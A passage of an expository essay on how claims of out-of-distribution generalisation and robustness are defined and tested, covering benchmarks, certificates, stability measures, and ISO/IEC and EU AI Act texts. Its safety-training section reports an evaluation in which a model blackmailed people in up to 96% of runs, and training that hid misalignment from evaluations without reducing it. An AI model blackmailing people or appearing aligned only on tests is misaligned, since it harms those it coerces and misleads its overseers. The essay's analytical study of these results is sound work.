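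The boundary of the covered region depends on the model's representation, the projection and a density threshold that Li and colleagues chose, so the same compound could be inside the region for one model and outside it for another. The boundary does not depend on the model's errors, so a model can still make correct predictions about a material outside the region.

### When failure defines the data

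Li and colleagues had access to all the training data. Outsiders usually can't see the training data of commercial language and image models, and some researchers have used poor performance as a sign that data are OOD. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, come close to making this part of the definition. They start with the usual condition that the test distribution differs from the training distribution, then consider a model "OOD" if it performs "significantly worse" on a significantly different distribution than on its intended target. "OOD" normally describes data, so they may only have meant that such a model fails on OOD data. But defining data as OOD by the drop in performance has strange consequences.

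Let c be the smallest increase in risk that counts as significantly worse. Data from Q are then OOD for the model f only if

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) > c,

where P is the training distribution. To generalise to Q with tolerance α, the model must satisfy

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ α.

Both conditions can hold only if α is larger than c. If every significant drop counts as failure, α cannot be larger than c, so by definition no model can generalise out of distribution.

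A larger tolerance avoids the contradiction but creates another problem. If c is 5 points, the second hospital's images are OOD by this definition for the X-ray model, which is 7 points less accurate there than at home. If the developers improve the model so that it loses only 2 points there, the images stop being OOD, although neither the images nor the training data have changed. The developers then cannot describe the improvement as better OOD generalisation.

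### OODBench and closed models

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning in a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The developers of many of these models publish neither the training data nor the model itself.

Lin and colleagues took images of everyday scenes and city streets from existing collections whose objects annotators had already labelled. For each image and object, two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well the object's name matched the image. A model flagged the pair if the score was below a threshold or if another name matched better. Pairs that both models flagged form the set OOD-H, for "hard", and pairs that only one flagged form OOD-S, for "simple". People then checked samples. The flagged pairs are supposed to show objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. The ID set consists of random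 pairs that neither rule excluded. The questions ask whether an image contains a given object, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |

GPT-4o and Gemini are closed models, so Lin and colleagues could not compare the benchmark with the models' training data and used the drop in performance instead. If a closed model does significantly better on the ID pairs than on the OOD pairs, and the difference is within the range found for open models, they conclude that the OOD pairs are also OOD for that model.

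But the OOD pairs may just be harder. Lin and colleagues chose them because CLIP or BLIP-2 had trouble with them, and used pairs without that trouble as the ID set. A model trained on plenty of half-hidden bicycles might still find them harder to spot than bicycles in full view. If we sort the home hospital's X-rays by how faint the shadows are, the X-ray model will probably do worse on the faintest, even though they come from the hospital that supplied its training data. The faint images, taken alone, do have a different distribution from the whole collection, but so do the clearest images, and the model would do better than usual on those.

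Lin and colleagues made a similar inference when deciding how many scoring models to use. The vision-language models did best on pairs selected by one scoring model and much worse on pairs selected by two. Most of them recovered somewhat with three or four. Lin and colleagues chose two, partly because they regard those pairs as the closest to OOD for the tested models. Their main evidence for this is the low accuracy.

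Suppose a new closed model scored 92% on both the ID pairs and OOD-H. This would be impressive, since every model in the table falls by more than 20 points. But the benchmark uses a drop in score to test whether the pairs are OOD for a closed model, so there would be no evidence that they were OOD for this one. The test therefore cannot show that a closed model succeeds out of distribution, only that it fails.

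For open models, Lin and colleagues offer a check that doesn't involve accuracy. They apply the same selection rules to a training split of the image data, which gives a set C of image–text pairs. For each model m, they calculate the overlap rate

r_m = H_m / |C|,

where H_m is the number of pairs in C that have a semantic match in the model's training corpus. The pairs count as OOD for the model if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for r_m is at most 5%. If 49 of 50 models meet this condition, they calculate that at least about 89% of comparable models would. They then use a statistical measure of the difference between two samples to argue that the pairs in C and those in the benchmark have practically the same distribution, so that the conclusion carries over.

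This is much better evidence, because a model could have almost no overlap with the benchmark and still answer every question correctly. However, the result depends on what counts as a match. The renditions in CLIP's training data show that a collection can contain hardly any near copies of the test images but millions of images of the same kind. In addition, the 89% estimate applies to closed models only if their developers collected data much as the developers of open models did, which outsiders do not know.

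An outsider without access to the training data can leave out the term "OOD". The claim that GPT-4o correctly answers 65% of these questions specifies a target and a level of performance, and checking it doesn't require the training data. That is enough for someone whose images resemble those in the benchmark. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on images unlike any it has seen, because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the benchmark images were of that kind.

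### Success on one target and failure on another

Even when a test set is plainly OOD, good performance on it may not carry over to another. The study by Boglioni and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerns natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned language models on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on seven others. Here are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, with 50% again the result of guessing:

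| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 both seem to have learned the task on MNLI. On PAWS, OLMo2 does better than OPT, which does no better than guessing. But OLMo2 does much worse than OPT on SciTail, so a paper that tested on only one of these datasets could favour either model, depending on the dataset.

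To remove the effect of ID accuracy, Boglioni and colleagues saved checkpoints of each model at intervals during fine-tuning. For each OOD dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy on that dataset from its ID accuracy. They then subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy to get a residual. The partial correlation between two OOD datasets is the correlation between their residuals.

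An invented example shows how much this can change the picture. Four checkpoints have the following accuracies on two OOD datasets, A and B:

| Checkpoint | ID | A | B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 62% | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 58% | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | 72% | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 68% | +2 | −2 |

The best straight-line fit to ID accuracy predicts 70% on A and 60% on B for the first two checkpoints, and 80% and 70% for the others. The accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.72, which looks like generalisation that transfers, but the residuals from the fit have a correlation of −1. Of two checkpoints with the same ID accuracy, the one that does better on A does worse on B.

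Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the real data. The sign of the partial correlation for a given pair of datasets could change with the model, and the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. Whether the models were trained on SNLI or MNLI made little difference.

Boglioni and colleagues compare checkpoints of the same model, so their finding is narrower than their paper's title suggests. A buyer choosing between different models doesn't need to remove the effect of ID accuracy and can make use of the tendency for better models to do better on many tests. The study also covers a single task, with small training sets and three runs per setting. Boglioni and colleagues do not know whether OPT and OLMo2 were originally trained on the test sets, so these might not be entirely OOD. Their checks for this were mostly inconclusive, though they suggest that the models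 had not memorised the data outright.

The choice of target can also reverse a comparison between training methods. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their partly forgetful version of CLIP on ImageNet in several ways. MIRO, a method meant to keep models robust, reached 62.7% on ImageNetV2, against 58.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, MIRO reached 33.2%, against 52.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

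### Claims about safety training

Developers of language models make similar claims when they train a model to behave well and report that the good behaviour generalises. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports results from the company's agentic misalignment evaluation, which puts a model in situations where it could take a harmful action such as blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, with no blackmail.

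A fall from 96% to 0% is a clear result for this target, but a score of 0% doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If 1,000 independent runs produced no blackmail, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The larger question is whether the models now behave better in general or have only learned to handle situations like those in the evaluation.

In one of Anthropic's own experiments, researchers trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a misalignment evaluation. The model's measured misalignment fell, but it did no better on separate auditing measures that the researchers had held out. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The training had made the evaluation nearly in-distribution, just as web drawings in CLIP's training data had done for its tests. Anthropic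 also trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This improved alignment, and Anthropic presents the result as OOD generalisation. That claim is more plausible here than it would be for the dilemma training, because the stories are much less similar to the evaluation.

OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and report that the gains extend beyond the training domains and persist under adversarial pressure. In the accompanying paper, they compare the model with a baseline given the same amount of compute, and find improvements on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks that they class as out-of-distribution.

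With so many benchmarks, the result does not depend on one lucky choice, and the baseline rules out extra computation as the cause. But a model can beat the baseline without meeting any fixed standard. It would count as improved whether it reduced a harmful behaviour from 40% of cases to 38% or eliminated it. The figure is also consistent with almost a fifth of the benchmarks showing no gain. Those benchmarks would refute the claim that training improves behaviour on every benchmark in the set, but not the claim that it usually helps. Even if the claim is only that it usually helps, a company deploying the model would want to know which behaviours failed to improve.

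The training distribution is harder to specify for these models than for an X-ray classifier. "Beyond the domains used for training" presumably refers to the scenarios in this last stage of training, not to everything the model was trained on earlier. But the earlier stages also affect the model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a description of how the model should behave, before the final alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed. A developer who describes only the final stage therefore leaves out part of what determines how the model behaves on new data.

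## How can a claim be tested when its domain is infinite or its target unknown?

A benchmark contains a finite number of test sets, but a claim may cover infinitely many cases. Suppose the developers of the X-ray model from the earlier sections claim that it stays at least 85% accurate at its home hospital when a scanner makes every image up to 20% brighter or darker. Nobody can test every brightness in that range. They may also make a claim about a hospital where nobody has labelled any images yet, so they cannot measure accuracy there.

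### Refutation and proof

One failure refutes a claim about every m in a domain. If accuracy drops to 80% when the images are 13% brighter, the claim is false, however well the model does at other settings. But when the domain is infinite, no finite number of passes proves the claim, because a model that passes at 1,000 settings could still fail at one between them.

Accuracy measured at one setting is an estimate, so to refute the claim, the developers need enough images there to rule out a true accuracy of 85%. A claim about a single prediction is easier to refute, because one nearby image with a different label is enough.

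The rules of an annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect this asymmetry. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets a condition on every input in a given region. It can prove the condition, refute it with a counterexample, or give no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it, which is easier than checking a proof that covers the whole region.

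Rounding errors can make even this uncertain. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one program could prove a condition while another supplied an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the limits. If the network's output violated the condition only with an allowance of 0.0001, the program that supplied the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a program that reported a proof.

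### Closing the gap between tested points

To draw a conclusion about an infinite domain from a finite number of tests, developers need to know how much performance can vary between the tested points. Suppose accuracy never changes by more than 0.5 points for each 1% change in brightness. The developers test 21 settings, from 20% darker to 20% brighter in steps of 2%, and the lowest accuracy is 86%. Every other setting is within 1% of a tested one, so, apart from sampling error, accuracy must be at least 85.5% throughout the range. This proof depends on the 0.5-point limit being correct. If the developers guessed the limit from the same 21 results, accuracy could still dip sharply between two tested settings.

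A classifier gives each label a score, and its margin is the winning label's lead over a rival. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input, and for some networks it can be calculated from the weights. If the margin at an image is greater than L × ε for every rival label, the label stays the same for every input within distance ε. For example, if the smallest margin is 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so one calculation covers infinitely many images. L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, so an image that fails this check may still be robust.

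A certificate of this kind is usually a proof about exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make such a certificate wrong. Murray altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding large constants that almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a computer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. An existing certifier, which its developers had formally verified for exact arithmetic, certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network labelled differently. A similar search on three models without such tampering found no failures at the usual values of ε. Murray's own certifier also bounds the rounding errors, so it certifies somewhat fewer images.

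These certificates concern single predictions. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, offer one for accuracy. Before classifying an image, their method changes its colours by a random amount. Two images that differ slightly in colour then become overlapping collections of images, so the model's chance of a correct answer is similar for both. If Q is any distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the training distribution P is at most ε, then

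|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ ψ(ε).

Here ε limits the average size of the colour change. If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, one valid choice is ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. For ε = σ/4 this is about 0.10, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. A larger σ makes the guarantee stronger but the images harder to classify.

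This method works with any underlying model, but the guarantee applies only to the version with random colour changes and assumes that the shift does not change the correct labels. Kumar and colleagues certify changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, each of which they can describe with a few numbers, but nobody has such a description of everything that differs between two hospitals.

### The smallest shift that breaks the claim

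Certificates like these need a domain that someone has specified beforehand. Developers who don't know how much the data will change can instead fix the highest acceptable risk, t, and look for the smallest shift that reaches it:

I(t) = inf D(Q, P) over all Q with R_Q(f) ≥ t.

Here D is a shift distance, and "inf" means, in effect, the smallest value. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn call this quantity stability in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022). They argue that people can more easily say how much error they would tolerate than how large a divergence they expect.

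Take a classifier with an error rate of 5%, a limit of 20%, and Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. The smallest breaking shift raises the probability of every misclassified input by the same factor and lowers the probability of all the others by the same factor, since any further change would add to the divergence without adding errors. The misclassified inputs go from 5% of the total to 20%, a factor of 4. The rest go from 95% to 80%, a factor of about 0.84. The divergence is therefore

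0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the 5% is exact, this also proves a claim about an infinite domain: the error rate stays below 20% under every distribution whose divergence from P is less than 0.14.

It is harder to say whether 0.14 nats is a large shift. Namkoong and colleagues point out that the same quantity limits how often chance alone would produce such a result. In a random batch of 100 patients from the original population, the probability of an error rate of 20% or more is at most e^(−0.14 × 100), less than one in a million. Real differences between hospitals can be much larger. In the study by Zech and colleagues, 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia. The divergence between those two rates is 0.88 nats, about six times the breaking shift of 0.14 nats. The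 classifier might still work at Mount Sinai, because a large shift may favour inputs that it gets right.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) proposed a closely related measure for statistical findings. They find the smallest shift that brings an estimate, such as a treatment effect, to zero, and report e^(−divergence) for that shift. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that the threshold should depend on how much shift one expects. If we apply their measure to the gap between the classifier's error rate and its limit, the s-value is e^(−0.14), or 0.87. We would have to raise the limit to about 38% to bring the s-value down to 0.6. The 0.6 threshold is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how much hospitals differ.

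When I(t) covers every possible reweighting, it also adds nothing to held-out accuracy for comparing models, as with the balls around the training distribution discussed earlier. The calculation used only the error rate of 5%, so every classifier with that error rate gets 0.14 nats.

We can distinguish the models by restricting which shifts count. Suppose 90% of patients can stand and 10% are X-rayed in bed. Model A is wrong for 5% of each group, while model B is wrong for 1% of those who stand and 41% of those in bed, which also averages 5%. If only the mix of the two groups can change, A's error stays at 5%, while B's reaches 20% when 47.5% of patients are in bed, a shift of 0.46 nats.

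Namkoong and colleagues did this with a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They then allowed only a few variables to shift, such as employment and health status, and set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times that of the best model.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Smallest breaking shift (nats) |
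|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |

LightGBM had the lowest error in 2015 but the smallest breaking shift. Its performance fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two models held steady. Namkoong and colleagues found that LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, whose distribution had changed. But the random forest had a much smaller breaking shift than logistic regression and still did about as well in later years. The researchers conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The breaking shifts are also estimates, because the researchers had to train another model to predict each person's chance of being misclassified.

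Restricting the shifts can also show which changes matter. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost the same regression line and p-value. In the first, an unrestricted shift can bring the slope to zero, with an s-value of 0.465, but a change in the distribution of the predictor X alone cannot. In the second, where the points follow a curve, changing the distribution of X alone is enough, with an s-value of 0.63. Anyone relying on the second slope in a new population would need to find out how X is distributed there.

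### Inputs that reweighting cannot create

Reweighting can make existing kinds of image more or less common, but it cannot produce an image with probability zero under P. If a new scanner adds a distinctive pattern to every image, the X-ray model might fail on all of them without affecting I(t). Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor for their purposes, because they study the distribution of costs rather than raw inputs.

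In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest shift that breaks a model, allowing the shift to alter inputs as well as reweight them. The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for altering an input, and θ₂ sets the penalty for changing its weight. They then find the combination of changes that reaches the risk limit with the lowest total penalty. When θ₁ is infinite, inputs can only be reweighted, and the measure reduces to the earlier ones.

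Under this measure, two classifiers with 5% error can get different results even without a restriction to certain groups. If a slight blur would turn many of one classifier's correctly classified images into errors, a smaller shift is enough to make it fail. But someone has to decide how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of reweighting, and that choice can change which model looks more stable. The measure also treats any change of label as infinitely large, so it doesn't cover cases where doctors at two hospitals disagree about labels.

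### Certify or reject

When developers have images from the target but no diagnoses for them, they can narrow the domain to one hospital and use testable learning with distribution shift, the approach mentioned earlier in which a learner either accepts the target data and returns a classifier, or rejects. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it by two conditions, each of which the learner has to meet with probability at least 1 − δ:

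- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the target is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a learner could be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting. Acceptance supports the claim, but rejection doesn't refute it, because the learner may reject when the inputs have shifted even if its classifier would have done well.

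The basic version assumes that a single rule, from a class known in advance, gives the correct label for every training and target input. In an invented example, the true rule has the form "ill if older than c". In the training data, everyone up to age 60 is healthy and everyone from 62 is ill. Any c between 60 and 62 fits, and the learner chooses 61. It then checks what share of target patients are between 60 and 62. If at most 2% are, the classifier's error on the target is at most 2%, because all the rules that fit the training data agree about everyone else. The learner could therefore safely accept even if every target patient were over 80.

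Klivans and colleagues apply this idea to halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. For other classes of rules, their algorithm compares averages, correlations and similar statistics of the two sets of inputs, and rejects if these differ too much.

Neither method can detect a change in the labels. If the new hospital has the same kinds of patient but every label is reversed, the inputs look the same as in training. Completeness then requires the learner to accept, even though the classifier may be wrong every time. The general version of the model allows for labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly, but it guarantees only an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the joint error from the Ben-David bound. With reversed labels λ is 1, so the bound allows any error rate. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ.

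Later work has improved the guarantee without removing λ. A common form of the limit is λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. Suppose the best joint rule, f*, is wrong on 4% of training inputs and 6% of target inputs, so λ is 10%, and no rule has a training error below 4%, so opt is 4%. The limit is then 14% plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proposes a stricter condition, which accepts a classifier only if it disagrees with each rule in the class on the target at most ε more often than that rule is wrong in training. An accepted classifier disagrees with f* on at most 4% plus ε of target inputs, and f* is wrong on 6% of them, so the classifier's error is at most 10% plus ε. The learner can check this condition without target labels, but λ still depends on those labels, so a developer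 who sees the learner accept cannot calculate the 10%.

Completeness also covers only the case where the two input distributions are identical, which rarely happens in practice. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) describes learners that succeed for large classes of target distributions. A result in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows the distributions to differ by an amount θ, but adds 4√θ to the error limit. This is 40 percentage points when θ = 0.01 and 4 when θ = 0.0001.

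The efficient algorithms also assume that training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that efficient algorithms need some such assumption, even for halfspaces, if certain long-standing problems in learning theory are as hard as researchers believe. Chest X-rays do not follow any distribution this simple, so these results do not yet provide a certificate for the X-ray model.

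### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, but without the guarantee. One uses the model's confidence in its answers. For the X-ray model, which is 92% accurate at its home hospital, developers would choose a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 92% of held-out images from that hospital. If its confidence exceeds the threshold on 80% of images at a new hospital, the predicted accuracy there is 80%. Another method uses how often different models give the same answer on the new images.

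Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order. The table shows three of the ten methods on five of the datasets. The third method measures how clearly a model's internal features separate the classes.

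| Target | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Class separation | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |

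Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and the confidence threshold on 19. Both did best on artificial corruptions and some re-collected datasets, and both failed on the two medical datasets in the table, where ranking models by agreement would have tended to put the worse ones first. Class separation worked on the medical datasets but not on ImageNetV2, so a developer would have to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a method.

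In CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the target is a subgroup on which models tend to do badly. On CelebA, models learn to associate blond hair with women, then misclassify blond men with high confidence. To test whether any narrow subgroup would cause such failures, Yu and colleagues applied five methods to single categories of another image dataset, where there was no strong misleading association. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. They conclude that misleading associations play a key role in the failures.

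Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show that a model meets a tolerance. If a method predicts accuracies of 90%, 88% and 86% for three models whose true accuracies are 70%, 68% and 66%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too high. Yu and colleagues chose rank correlation partly because only a few methods estimate accuracy directly. Rank correlation is a good measure for choosing between models, but a hospital that requires at least 80% accuracy needs to know the accuracy itself.

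Better methods could reduce these errors, but no method can work for every shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced the confidence-threshold method, proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the available data determine target accuracy only if they also determine how the target inputs are labelled. Determining the labelling requires an assumption about the shift, and more unlabelled images cannot replace that assumption, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also points out.

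Certificates depend on assumptions too, but those assumptions are explicit, and the limit on the error holds whenever they are true. A sound learner can also decline to answer, whereas the confidence-threshold method returns an accuracy estimate for any set of images. That estimate would still be 80% if the new hospital reversed all its labels. The method's success on 19 datasets is evidence about a twentieth only if the new shift resembles the earlier ones, which is itself a claim of OOD generalisation. Its predictions can still help developers decide which hospitals to check first. By the formula given earlier, 738 independently sampled and labelled images from one hospital are enough to estimate accuracy there to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however its data differ from the training data.

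## How do standards and laws define robustness?

A hospital and a developer can agree on what "robust" means, but a regulator needs a definition that applies to many products. Standards bodies and the European Union have written about robustness in general terms, but their texts differ in what must stay stable, under which changes, and within what tolerance.

### "Any circumstances"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). The definition appears in TR 24029-1, their technical report giving an overview of methods for neural networks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC later approved the same text as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023* (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

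Read literally, this definition has an unlimited domain and a tolerance of zero. No model that has learned anything meets it, because its performance would drop if the labels were reversed, which is also a circumstance. A note to the definition explains that the wording is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other kinds of circumstance, so "any" may mean "of whatever kind" rather than "every single one". Under that milder reading, someone still has to specify which circumstances count.

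The rest of the technical report leaves that to the user. Developers first state their robustness goals and metrics, then plan and run tests. When they use statistical methods, a robustness property consists of one or more thresholds that the metrics must meet on some test data. If the system fails, they return to an earlier step and may "modify or add metrics". A developer whose X-ray model failed on accuracy could try again with AUC. The report contains no rule against this because it only provides background on methods.

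Newer drafts keep the phrase. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a draft quality model for AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain "functional correctness under any circumstances", where functional correctness means giving correct results with the needed precision. According to a note in the same draft, AI systems do not usually provide this in all observed circumstances. The note is compatible with the definition because robustness is now a matter of degree, but the definition gives no way to calculate that degree. It therefore does not determine whether a model that fails badly at one hospital in twenty is more or less robust than a model that fails slightly at all twenty.

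### A draft that asks for the missing details

The draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a newer part of the neural network series that covers statistical methods, repeats the "any circumstances" definition but calls it a general goal that involves several properties (ISO/IEC, 2025). An organisation that follows the draft must document the intended domain of use and state whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside that domain. If it assesses robustness outside the domain, it must name other domains or give criteria for unusual circumstances.

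The draft's example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise tests its in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests its OOD robustness. A change in the proportions of speakers also counts as OOD. Suppose the system recognises 86% of men's words and 94% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90%. If 80% of the speakers are men, its accuracy falls to 87.6%, although it processes each speaker's words exactly as before.

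The draft uses "OOD" mainly to mean outside the intended domain, whereas machine learning researchers usually mean outside the training distribution. If developers train a model on X-rays from one hospital but intend it for use at three, X-rays from the other two are OOD in the researchers' sense but in-domain under the draft.

To assess robustness by the drop in performance, developers compare results on in-domain and out-of-domain data. They must set a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the measured drop is below it. This closes the loophole in the 2021 workflow, at least for the threshold. But the rule still has three weaknesses:

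- It has no minimum for performance, so a classifier that always gives the same answer can pass.
- It compares the measured drop with the threshold and leaves no margin for sampling error, so a small test can miss a large drop.
- A wider intended domain can make the drop look smaller. The X-ray model is 92%, 85% and 61% accurate at its three hospitals, or about 79% on average. If it scores 75% at a fourth, the drop is 17 points from the home hospital but only 4 from the average of all three.

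The draft partly guards against the last problem by requiring developers to check each part of the intended domain against its own threshold, which would reveal the 61%. It also distinguishes methods that can support a verdict from those that can only rank models. For instance, under the draft, developers should use measures of the curvature of a network's output only to compare networks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

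The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

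The first requirement sets a threshold but gives no number for it. The second resembles an objective, since it requires as much resilience as possible without defining how much is enough. Article 15 does not specify a metric, a set of changes or a maximum acceptable drop in performance. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions that accompany it, and Article 13, on transparency, extends this to robustness and to foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A buyer should therefore learn what the provider tested, but neither article specifies what the provider has to test.

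Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define "robustness" or "consistent" performance, or specify what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness. They read the Act as treating accidental disturbances as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. On this reading, resistance to adversarial examples belongs mainly to cybersecurity, whereas the ISO/IEC draft classes it as in-domain robustness. A provider who reports that a model "passed the robustness test" may therefore have tested something the Act treats as cybersecurity.

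The table compares the four texts. The last row gives the draft's procedure based on performance drops, because the draft's general definition is the same as the one in the first row.

| Text | What must stay stable | Under which changes | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1, definition | Level of performance | Any circumstances | None stated |
| Draft 25059 | Functional correctness | Any circumstances | None stated, but robustness has degrees |
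| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and attacks | "Appropriate", "as resilient as possible" |
| Draft 24029-3, procedure | A metric suited to the task | Those in the documented domains | A threshold set beforehand |

### Where the European standards stand

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn these general duties into technical requirements. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the requested standards include separate specifications for accuracy and for robustness, and an annex will map the Act's requirements to the clauses of each standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

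The Commission originally set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for the AI Act standards. The draft European standard meant to cover accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), shows that comments closed there on 6 January 2026 and lists it as a project, not as a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* page shows that the companion draft on logging reached the enquiry stage, when national members vote and comment, only on 28 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that another standard written for the Act was adopted on 12 July 2026, but it covers how providers organise their work, not how robust a system must be.

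The remaining standards may be published sooner under a faster procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that allows a draft to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so if the robustness standard takes this route, a complaint that its thresholds are too vague might not change the first edition.

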